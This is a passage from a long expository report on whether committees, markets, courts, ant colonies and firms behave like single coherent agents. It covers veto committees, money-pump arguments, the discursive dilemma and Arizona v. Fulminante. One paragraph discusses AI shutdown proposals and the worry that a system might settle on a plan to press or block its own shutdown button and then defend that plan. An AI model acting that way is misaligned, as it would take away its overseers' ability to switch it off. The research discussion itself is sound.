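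Ngo's theory could still justify its extra complexity by predicting choices that a unitary model gets wrong. Critch's theorem suggests that, after a surprising event, an agent with fixed goals should revise only its beliefs, while a coalition whose members have bet on their predictions should also give more weight to the goals of the members who expected the event. Testing this would require knowing beforehand what each subagent expected, and Ngo's theory does not yet provide a way to find out.

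## A committee in which every member has a veto

Partners who merge their goals have to agree on how much weight each goal gets. Many groups avoid this by changing nothing unless every member consents, as when joint owners can sell a house only if all of them sign. These vetoes protect a group from exploitation but can leave it without a utility function.

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (2019) illustrates this with a committee that chooses pizza toppings. It has two members, here called Pia and Milo. Pia wants pepperoni, Milo wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. They swap one pizza for another only if at least one of them gains and neither loses.

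| | Pia's utility | Milo's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

If the committee has plain cheese, it accepts a swap to any other pizza. If it has pepperoni, Pia vetoes a swap to mushroom, and if it has mushroom, Milo vetoes a swap to pepperoni, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has.

Nobody can turn the committee into a money pump, even though its behaviour may look irrational to an outsider. Every swap it accepts raises the sum of Pia's and Milo's utilities, so no series of swaps, with or without a fee, can bring it back to its starting point.

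It is less obvious that the committee has no utility function. An observer could assign the four pizzas utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and suppose that the committee doesn't bother to swap pizzas of equal utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains how to tell indifference from a gap in preferences. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

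Suppose the pepperoni pizza comes with a free drink, worth 0.1 to each member. The committee prefers pepperoni with the drink to pepperoni without it. But if it has mushroom, Milo still vetoes a swap to pepperoni with the drink, and if it has pepperoni with the drink, Pia vetoes a swap to mushroom. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give mushroom the same number as pepperoni with the drink and the same number as pepperoni without it, while giving pepperoni a higher number with the drink than without. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out in detail the assumptions about rational choice that this test relies on.

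Some functions fit the original four pizzas in the weaker sense that whenever the committee prefers one pizza to another, the preferred pizza has the higher number. One such function gives cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. Swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom gives another, but each function wrongly implies that the committee prefers one of those two pizzas to the other.

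### How many members a preference order needs

Wentworth points out that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The smallest committee that will do is the order dimension of the preferences, a concept that the mathematicians Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941. Each member ranks all the options without ties, and the committee prefers A to B exactly when every member does:

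$$A \succ B \iff u_i(A) > u_i(B)\ \text{ for every member } i = 1,\dots,d$$

The order dimension is the smallest *d* for which such rankings exist. A complete ranking has dimension 1, because one member is enough. Pia and Milo's ordering of the four pizzas has dimension 2, because both rank the cheese pizza last and the pizza with both toppings first but disagree about the two in between.

More gaps in a committee's preferences do not necessarily require more members. If a committee has no preference between any two of ten pizzas, two members with opposite rankings can represent this. A committee that always welcomes extra toppings, but never gives one up to get others, needs as many members as there are toppings. Three toppings allow eight possible pizzas, so representing preferences over those eight takes three members. For four or more options, the number of members needed is never more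 than half the number of options.

The dimension is only the minimum number of members that could produce the preferences. A committee of twelve whose members rank the options in only two different ways also has dimension 2, and so does one person whose preferences have the same gaps. Wentworth suggests that people behave approximately like such a committee, which would explain why they often stick with what they have. But reluctance to change would explain this too.

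### Markets and hidden wealth

Wentworth also uses the committee to describe systems whose preferences depend on their history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. We can remove the inconsistency by treating "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as separate outcomes. As with tea, coffee and juice, splitting the outcomes helps predict choices only if an observer can measure the hidden difference between them, such as who owns what in a market.

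Suppose Ada always keeps 80 per cent of her wealth in gold and Ben always keeps 20 per cent of his in gold, and both keep the rest in shares. Each starts with €100, and they bet €60 on an election. The prices of gold and shares don't change.

| | Ada's wealth | Ben's wealth | Gold they hold | Shares they hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election | €100 | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| If Ada wins the bet | €160 | €40 | €136 | €64 |
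| If Ben wins the bet | €40 | €160 | €64 | €136 |

An observer who sees only prices and totals would think that this small market had changed its taste for gold. The market resembles the couple whose spending changed with the wife's Pareto weight, with wealth in place of the weight. The market also has no preference between the two results of the bet, because getting from one to the other would require the winner to give money away, which the winner would refuse to do.

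Economists often model a market as a representative agent, one imaginary buyer whose choices match everyone's combined. William Gorman showed in 1953 that this works for every distribution of wealth only if everyone, rich or poor, would spend an extra euro in the same way. Ada and Ben don't meet this condition, because Ada would put 80 cents of it into gold and Ben would put in 20.

Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that a market's total demand retains little of the rationality of individual traders. They studied excess demand, which is what traders want to buy minus what they already have. When every trader maximises an ordinary utility function, total excess demand has three general properties. It changes smoothly with prices, it stays the same if all prices double, and the value of what traders want to buy equals the value of what they want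 to sell. Debreu proved that, as long as no price gets too close to zero, any pattern with these properties is the excess demand of some group of rational traders no larger than the number of goods. Total demand for bread can therefore rise when its price rises, and a market's demand can violate GARP, even though every trader obeys GARP.

The mathematician can choose whatever tastes and holdings produce the required pattern, so the theorem shows what markets could do but not what they usually do. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory becomes testable again if economists can observe each trader's income as well as the prices. Likewise, the observer of Ada and Ben could predict their holdings after learning who won the bet.

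Alan Kirman used these results in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) to argue against representative agents in general. A representative agent that matches a market's present choices may still respond differently from the market when the government introduces a tax. It may also prefer one situation to another when every actual person prefers the opposite, which makes it a poor guide to policy.

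### A contract that removes the vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind about vetoes, after an argument from Nate Soares, another AI researcher. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that members with vetoes miss gains they could all share, and would sign a contract to get them. Their example is again a pizza committee, this time with the two of them as members.

| | John's utility | David's utility |
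|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose they start each evening with cheese and receive three offers in turn, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. They accept an offer only if both prefer it to what they have. If mushroom comes first and anchovy second, John vetoes the anchovy. If anchovy comes first and pepperoni second, David vetoes the pepperoni.

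John and David could make a deal in which John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The table gives the pizza they end up with, on average, over 64 evenings.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
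| Only John gives way | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Both give way | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.25 |
| John gives way, David does so two times in three | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

If both always give way, nearly all the gain goes to John, and David would lose if pepperoni were offered much more often. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery. In this example, John always gives way, and a random draw before the first offer decides whether David does too, with a two-thirds chance that he does. Anchovy is then as common as before, but three evenings of mushroom become evenings of pepperoni, which both members prefer.

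Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this example. They call preferences strongly incomplete if an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. They argue that whenever such a trio exists, a suitable lottery can make B sometimes occur in place of A without changing how often C occurs. The members therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until no such trio remains.

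At that point, the options fall into tiers. The committee has no preference between options in the same tier and prefers every option in a higher tier to every option in a lower one. Numbering the tiers gives a utility function. Pia and Milo's four original pizzas already formed three tiers, with pepperoni and mushroom together in the middle. Adding the free drink made their preferences strongly incomplete.

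Wentworth and Lorell also apply the argument to markets. If a market has no representative agent, its traders must be missing gains they could share, so a broker could arrange the right contracts and charge a fee. But they assume the members agree about which offers are likely. Traders who disagree will want to bet, as Ada and Ben did. Wentworth and Lorell hope that bets and insurance could repair the argument, but Critch and Russell's theorem suggests otherwise. It implies that an efficient contract between people with different beliefs shifts weight towards whoever predicts better. Even a market with every possible contract would then have no fixed utility function over gold and shares.

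### Money pumps and coherence theorems

Many writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system will maximise expected utility. They appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any other agent will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to four conditions on preferences and isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that are certain to lose money, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

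A critic replied in the comments with a short proof that an agent with a price for every swap must avoid cyclic preferences to escape money pumps. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. The critic also acknowledged that an agent with a price for every swap must already have complete preferences.

Ruth Chang suggested a separate money pump for completeness in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). It works on a diner who has the same preference gaps as Pia and Milo's committee but, unlike the committee, is willing to swap between unranked pizzas. The diner swaps pepperoni with a free drink for mushroom, then mushroom for pepperoni without the drink. Neither swap goes against the diner's preferences, but together they leave the diner with the original pizza and no drink.

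Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. After giving up pepperoni with the drink, the diner may keep the mushroom pizza but may not take pepperoni without the drink. Thornley shows that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last trade to the first. An agent with this much foresight never enters a situation where every option is worse than something it could have had earlier.

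Gustafsson objects that once the diner holds the mushroom pizza, the drink is no longer available and so should not matter. This follows from decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this principle as the critical assumption behind money pump arguments. Gustafsson adds that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify Thornley's rule, since completing one's preferences would avoid them too.

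Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires complete preferences. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that it does not, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists require only that preferences could be made complete without contradiction. For predicting behaviour, Thornley's argument is stronger than Gustafsson's, because a system that remembers what it turned down can follow the rule whether or not Gustafsson would call it rational.

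### A rule that leaves preferences incomplete

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's idea into a general rule by adapting a choice rule of Bradley's. At each step the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from where it stands, then picks any of them that was not worse than another of them from an earlier point of view. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds even when chance affects the outcome, and whether the agent replans at every step, reasons backwards from the end or sticks to its original plan. (With replanning, the proof requires that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.)

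In the comments, Wentworth replied that the agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's example of a mule that can't compare hay with water helps explain the disagreement. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, an onlooker can predict that it will eat hay. But if it faces the same choice tomorrow, it might walk to the water, whereas a mule that preferred hay would choose hay again.

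Petersen also studied agents that discover options they had not foreseen. Suppose the options are eggs and albums, and the agent can compare any two eggs or any two albums but never an egg with an album. However many choices it faces, either the best egg or the best album remains acceptable to it. This result doesn't cover John and David's pizzas, because it assumes that if A is comparable with B and B with C, then A is comparable with C. Sausage is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy, but mushroom is not comparable with anchovy.

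Wentworth and Petersen were arguing about Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that have no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so that they would not spend resources on influencing when it happens. Wentworth worries that a system could settle on a plan to press or block the shutdown button and then defend that plan. Petersen replies that the full proposal contains further rules to prevent this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task. This violates continuity instead of completeness.

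The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness does work against systems judged only by their behaviour, but still denies that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility. One reason is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however tiny, violates continuity but never suffers a guaranteed loss. Another is that exploitability may cost less than removing it. A company board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet many such companies do well. Exploiting the board would require someone who knows its preferences and can offer it the right trades, and that person might find ordinary fraud easier. Making every choice consistent also takes computing power that a system could use for something else. Bales concludes that competitive pressure may push AI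 systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often, without taking them all the way. (How consistently language models behave in practice is a question for experiments, which a later section covers.)

### Foresight, bargaining and choice rules

John and David's contract depends on their thinking about the whole evening when they sign it, but judging each offer only by the pizza they would get when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the inconsistency and suggest that it fits systems whose preferences a designer or natural selection shaped in advance. If the members also looked ahead while trading, they might accept mushroom in the hope of exchanging it for sausage. The value of a mushroom pizza would then fall as the last offer approached, and the contract would have to specify a policy for the whole evening instead of a fixed ranking.

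The members also need to strike a deal and keep it. They can divide the gain in different ways, since John does better if David always gives way and David does better with the lottery. Wentworth and Lorell admit that if bargaining breaks down, the preferences stay incomplete. Enforcement matters because one time in three the draw lets David keep his veto. John would then want his own veto back, since his expected utility for the evening drops to 3.16, below the 3.23 he would get if both kept their vetoes.

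A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences has no members who could profit from a contract, so its rule for choosing between gambles matters. Given the same offers, the contract and the vetoes lead each evening either to the same pizza or to two pizzas that the agent can't rank. The contract replaces mushroom with anchovy on some evenings and anchovy with pepperoni on others, but it never replaces mushroom with pepperoni on a single evening, so the improvement appears only in the totals over many evenings.

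Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses two principles that conflict in this case. Stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the contract, because it offers better overall chances. Statewise maximality allows the agent not to prefer it, because keeping the vetoes is certain not to produce a worse pizza. John and David don't face this conflict, since each has a complete utility function and expects to gain. The argument for signing is therefore stronger for a committee of people than for a single mind with gaps in its preferences.

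To forecast what a real committee will do, an observer should find out whether its members can link separate decisions and hold each other to the bargain. If John and David can, they will agree to swap mushroom for anchovy; otherwise, John will veto the swap.

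## A court that votes issue by issue

Unlike a committee whose members hold vetoes, a court has to decide its cases, so judges who disagree normally go by the majority. But most cases raise several connected issues, and the majority's answers to them can contradict each other even when each judge is consistent. A court's coherence is therefore measured by logical consistency, meaning whether its judgments could all be true together.

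The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager illustrated the problem with a contract dispute. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly to the facts as that judge sees them. Yet a majority finds a valid contract, a majority finds a breach, and a majority finds no liability, a combination the law rules out. This can happen because different pairs of judges form the first two majorities, and only Judge 3 finds both a valid contract and a breach.

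Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call it the discursive paradox or dilemma, because it can affect any group that has to give reasons for what it does. They imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority refuses, the party has three policies that each have majority support, but it can pay for them together only by borrowing.

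### Arizona v. Fulminante

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) is a real example. Oreste Fulminante, suspected of murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter in Arizona, was in a federal prison in New York for an unrelated crime. Another prisoner, Anthony Sarivola, a paid FBI informant posing as a gangster, offered to protect him from inmates who had heard that he had killed a child, but only if Fulminante told him about it. Fulminante confessed. An Arizona jury heard the confession and convicted him, and he was sentenced to death. The Arizona Supreme Court ordered a new trial without the confession, and the state appealed.

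The nine justices had to settle three issues. The first was whether Sarivola coerced the confession. If he did, the second was whether using a coerced confession could ever be a "harmless error", meaning one that, beyond reasonable doubt, made no difference to the verdict, and the third was whether it was harmless in this case. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and using it either could never be harmless or was not harmless in this case.

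| Justices | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on these views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | gave no view | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | no, 5–4 |

The majority's answers to the three issues imply a new trial. But only four justices held views that implied one, so a direct vote on the outcome would have upheld the conviction. Anthony Kennedy's vote decided which method the court followed. He thought the confession had not been coerced, but he accepted the contrary finding of five colleagues "in the interests of providing a clear mandate" to the Arizona court. He then joined the four who wanted a new trial, so Fulminante got one.

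No justice held all three of the positions that the court adopted. Byron White wrote the court's opinion on the first and third issues and a dissent on the second, while William Rehnquist wrote the court's opinion on the second and a dissent on the other two. An observer who treated the court as one agent, with the majority's answers as its beliefs, would still have correctly predicted the new trial, but one who counted the outcomes that each justice's own views implied would not. The single-agent model predicted correctly because Kennedy thought the court should act on its answers as a single judge would.

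### List and Pettit's theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the paradox. An aggregation rule, in their sense, is a procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's. They considered any group of two or more people that has to judge at least two separate claims, such as "there was a valid contract" and "there was a breach", and also whether both are true. They wanted the rule to meet three conditions:

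1. It works for every possible combination of members' views, provided each member's own views are rational (universal domain).
2. It gives every member the same influence (anonymity).
3. It treats all claims alike, so that the group's judgment on a claim depends only on who accepts it, and two claims with the same supporters get the same answer (systematicity).

The group's judgments must also be as rational as its members'. For every claim, the group must accept either the claim or its denial (completeness) but never both (consistency), and it must accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts (deductive closure). List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions.

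The contract case alone shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the court accepts a claim depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept each of "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable", so the court must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because a valid contract and a breach imply liability. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, which are "no valid contract", "no breach" and "liable". These also contradict each other, because liability requires both a valid contract and a breach.

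The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges. The extra judges come in pairs, in which one finds both a contract and a breach and the other finds neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so the claims still have equal support. In a court with an even number of judges, half may find the defendant liable and half not, in which case the rule must accept both answers or neither.

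List and Pettit describe their conditions as minimal, but they acknowledge that systematicity is demanding. It prevents a court from treating liability as a conclusion that depends on the other two issues, which is how lawyers would normally see it. The theorem therefore allows for consistent groups, but they have to break one of the conditions.

Its famous predecessor is a theorem about preferences that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking if it also respects unanimous preferences, makes nobody a dictator, and ranks any two options solely by how the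 members rank those two. In a companion paper, List and Pettit (2004) compared the two theorems and concluded that neither follows trivially from the other. Franz Dietrich and List later derived Arrow's theorem from a more general result about judgments.

### Ways out and what they cost

Most groups escape the theorem by giving up systematicity. They can vote on the premises, here contract and breach, and derive the conclusion from the results. The contract court would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. Members must also agree on which issues are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Premise voting also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. Judge 1 believes that there was a valid contract but opposes liability. Judge 1 can vote against the contract, changing the majority on that issue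 so that the court finds the defendant not liable.

Alternatively, a court can vote only on the conclusion. This follows the majority's view of the outcome and removes Judge 1's reason to lie, but the court then can't use the majority's views on contract and breach to explain its decision. Lower courts need such explanations to decide later cases, which is why Kennedy wanted a clear mandate.

A group can also rank its issues, settle them in that order, and treat earlier decisions as binding, so the result depends on the order. Any group that always follows its past decisions does this, even if unintentionally. The political party would do it by letting its January and June votes settle the question in September.

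| Issues the contract court decides first | What it must conclude about the third |
|---|---|
| Valid contract (yes), breach (yes) | Liable |
| Valid contract (yes), liability (no) | No breach |
| Breach (yes), liability (no) | No valid contract |

The judges' opinions are the same in every row, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the court's view of what happened.

A group can instead give up anonymity by delegating its decisions. If one member decides everything, the group is as consistent as that member, but the others' views no longer count. A milder version lets someone resolve contradictions only when they arise, subject to appeal. List and Pettit compare this to a company whose directors keep its policies consistent and whose shareholders can revolt.

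A group can also require more than a simple majority and accept that some issues will stay open. With *k* issues, it avoids contradictions if it accepts a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do. Each accepted claim is then opposed by less than 1/*k* of the group. Since there are at most *k* accepted claims, their opponents together cannot make up the whole group, so at least one member accepts every claim. That member's views are consistent, so the accepted claims are too. The threshold can be hard to meet. With three issues and three judges, the rule requires unanimity. In *Fulminante*, it would have required seven votes out of nine, and no position received more than five.

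Some groups never need a way out, because their members' views line up. Suppose the members can stand in a row so that, on every issue, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. In a group with an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are exactly that person's and are just as consistent. Such a group is easy to forecast, since an observer can model it as its middle member. The three contract judges cannot stand in such a row, and discussion doesn't always bring people into one. (Voting rules also make a difference in simulated countries of AI agents, which a later section describes.)

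### Groups with views of their own

List and Pettit give the example of three workers in a worker-owned company who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
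| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the workers vote on the premises, they give up the pay rise even though every one of them thinks they should keep it. They could instead keep the pay rise and stay consistent by rejecting one of the premises, but each premise is accepted by two of the three workers. So if the group is consistent and has a view on all four questions, it must hold at least one view that most of its members reject.

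In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit built a theory of group agents on this point. A group agent is an organised group that forms its own judgments and goals and acts on them. To pursue a goal over time, it must keep its judgments consistent, so it cannot always adopt the majority's view on each issue as it comes up. An observer therefore cannot infer the group's view on an issue from the members' views on that issue alone. The group's view depends on the members' judgments across all the issues and on how the group combines them. List and Pettit conclude that such a group is an agent in its own right, without supposing that it has a collective consciousness.

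Other philosophers see only individuals acting under rules. Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. The workers' case is a good counterexample to this simple version, because the group acts on a conclusion that no member accepts. Kirk Ludwig offers a more careful version in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), where he analyses the actions of institutions as the actions of individuals who occupy roles and follow shared rules. On this account, the workers' decision consists of three sets of votes and an agreement on how to count them, and describing the group as a fourth agent adds nothing.

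Ludwig's approach is better for forecasting when an observer knows the votes and the counting rule, since they determine the result. But observers often know only what a group has decided in the past. A lawyer can predict that a lower court will apply harmless-error analysis to a coerced confession because the Supreme Court approved it in 1991. The lawyer doesn't need to know that a different majority, sharing only Kennedy with the first, ordered the new trial.

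The individualist account is also harder to use when a group has no fixed rule for resolving contradictions. List and Pettit describe groups that take a trial vote, compare the result with their earlier commitments, and discuss which judgment to give up. To predict what such a group will do, an observer has to know both what the members themselves believe and what they think the group is committed to. Ludwig could answer that these are still individuals' thoughts, and Kennedy's wish for a clear mandate was certainly his own. The disagreement is then about whether to count the group as an additional agent, and the two sides could make the same forecasts.

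Consistency on one occasion is also weak evidence of agency. If three workers vote once and never meet again, they have made a single choice, and many different goals would explain it. An observer has much more to test when a party revises its spending plans year after year to fit its earlier promises, even as its leaders change.

List and Pettit assume that a human being is a single agent by nature, and ask whether a group can be one too. The philosopher Carol Rovane rejects that assumption. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) and later work, she argues that rational unity always takes effort. People make that effort when they have projects that require them to bring all their beliefs and aims together, work out what follows and act on the result. They can do this within a whole human life, within part of one, or across several. A group that deliberates from a single point of view can therefore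 be an agent in the same sense as a person, while a human being who keeps some commitments separate from others may contain more than one agent.

Rovane's view fits the cases in this report better than a sharp division between persons and groups. Many supermarket customers showed no detectable consistency in how they bought meat, and some smokers needed a locked account to carry out their own plans. Her view also explains why Kennedy's vote mattered so much, since he set aside his own conclusion to give the court a coherent one. But effort cannot be the only source of coherence, because some groups are coherent without any member trying to make them so.

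### Ant colonies that choose better than ants

Rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in colonies of a few hundred workers and often have to move to a new nest. Inside Science's *When Ants Get Together to Make a Decision* (2012) describes how they choose one with no ant in charge. Scouts inspect possible sites, judging features such as the size of the entrance and the cavity. A scout that likes a site leads another ant there, and if the second ant likes it too, she fetches a third. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, they carry the rest of the colony to it.

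Biologists use decoys to test whether the ants choose coherently. If a chooser is torn between nests A and B, its preference should not change when a third nest becomes available that is worse than B in some respect and better in none. People often fail this test, because the decoy makes B look good by comparison. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports an experiment on 26 colonies. Nest A was dark, which the ants like, but had a large entrance, which they don't. Nest B was bright and had a small entrance. The colonies split about evenly between the two, and adding decoys did not affect their choices.

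That experiment did not include ants choosing alone. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same kind of choice to isolated ants and to whole colonies. The isolated ants' preference between the two good nests depended on which decoy they had encountered, but the colonies' preference did not. Averaging can remove random mistakes, but the colonies avoided a systematic mistake that all the ants were prone to.

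In their next experiment, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt had single ants and whole colonies choose from either two nests or eight, half of which were unsuitable.

| | Two nests | Eight nests |
|---|---|---|
| Single ant | Usually chose well | Suitable nest 50% of the time |
| Colony | Suitable nest about 90% of the time | Suitable nest about 90% of the time |

A single ant choosing among eight nests did no better than chance, according to Science News. It had to visit many sites and keep track of them. In a colony, each ant visited only one or two, and the colony compared nests through competition between groups of recruits. This probably also explains the decoy result, since an ant that has seen only one nest cannot be misled by a comparison. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) likewise describes a colony's preferences as more than the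 sum of its workers' comparisons.

Colonies also use time more sensibly than single ants do. When two nests are almost equally good, picking the worse one does little harm, so a rational chooser should decide quickly. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (2019) found that colonies did this, whereas single ants, like people, took longer to choose between similar nests than between different ones.

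The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single ant. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) point out in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* that workers rarely decide alone in nature and did not evolve to do well on their own. An isolated ant is more like a juror trying a case alone than like a shopper. A colony's task is also easier than a court's in one respect, because the colony chooses one nest and does not have to give consistent answers to several connected questions. The discursive dilemma therefore cannot arise.

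Colonies do not always choose better than single ants. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices* covers a later experiment in which Sasaki, Pratt and their colleagues varied how much two nests differed in quality. Colonies did better when the difference was small, but when it was largest, single ants were right 90 per cent of the time and colonies at most 80 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that recruitment leads to more recruitment. When the nests are hard to tell apart, this amplifies a slight advantage that one ant could easily miss. But it can also amplify an early mistake when the choice is easy, so that the colony moves into a nest that most single ants would have rejected.

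The same feedback can make a group's preferences depend on the options available. Slime moulds, which also have no central decision-maker, change their preference between two foods when a third appears. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) notes that *Temnothorax* colonies are immune to such reversals only in some situations. An observer predicting where a colony will move should therefore consider how different the nests are and how strongly the ants recruit, even if decoys have not changed the colony's preference in any test so far.

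## A company: electricity bidding in Texas and fake accounts at Wells Fargo

Unlike an ant colony, where no ant is in charge, a company has owners, a chief executive and layers of managers who can give orders. Economists usually model it as a single agent that seeks profit. On this model, a company's coherence is the profit it earns as a share of the most it could have earned, given what its staff could have known at the time.

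### The profit-maximiser and its rivals

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because giving an order is often cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task. A chain of command can impose one plan on many people. A common budget also helps. Alice's and Bob's utilities had no common unit, but a company's departments all report their results in money. Shareholders who would never agree on a holiday can agree that the company should earn more, because each can spend their share as they like. (The agreement may break down if one of them lives beside the company's factory and breathes its smoke.)

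Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms that happen to make profits survive and others copy them. An economist can therefore predict what surviving firms do without assuming that anyone in them wanted or calculated it. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned anything. Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that firms behave as if they maximised profit, much as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations.

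Alchian's argument supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's. A firm can survive without making the most profit possible, as long as it makes some profit and keeps up with its actual competitors. Sidney Winter added in 1964 that selection cannot favour a good way of deciding unless the firm keeps using it long enough to grow. We should therefore expect selection to work best on large, frequent choices in markets where weak firms soon fail.

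In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling rejected the view of the firm as an individual. They described it as a web of contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders and suppliers, and compared its behaviour to that of a market. Their main concern was the principal–agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another to act on its behalf (the agent), but the agent has different goals and its actions are hard to observe. For example, a manager who owns a whole company will buy a €1,000 desk only if it is worth at least €1,000 to the manager. After selling 70 per cent of the shares, the same manager bears only €300 of the cost, and so will buy the desk even if it is worth only €400 to the manager. The other owners can pay for audits or tie the manager's salary to profit, but these measures also cost money, so some waste usually remains.

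Richard Cyert and James March put more weight on conflict and limited attention. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they treat a company as a coalition whose members never fully settle their differences. The sales department wants many varieties in stock, the factory wants long runs of one variety, and the finance department wants an empty warehouse. The company sets an acceptable level for each goal and deals with whichever one it is currently missing. If storage becomes more expensive, a profit-maximiser reconsiders production and sales together. Cyert and March's firm changes nothing until the warehouse exceeds its budget, and then looks for a solution in the warehouse. (Graham Allison applied a similar idea about routines to governments.)

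### Bidding for electricity in Texas

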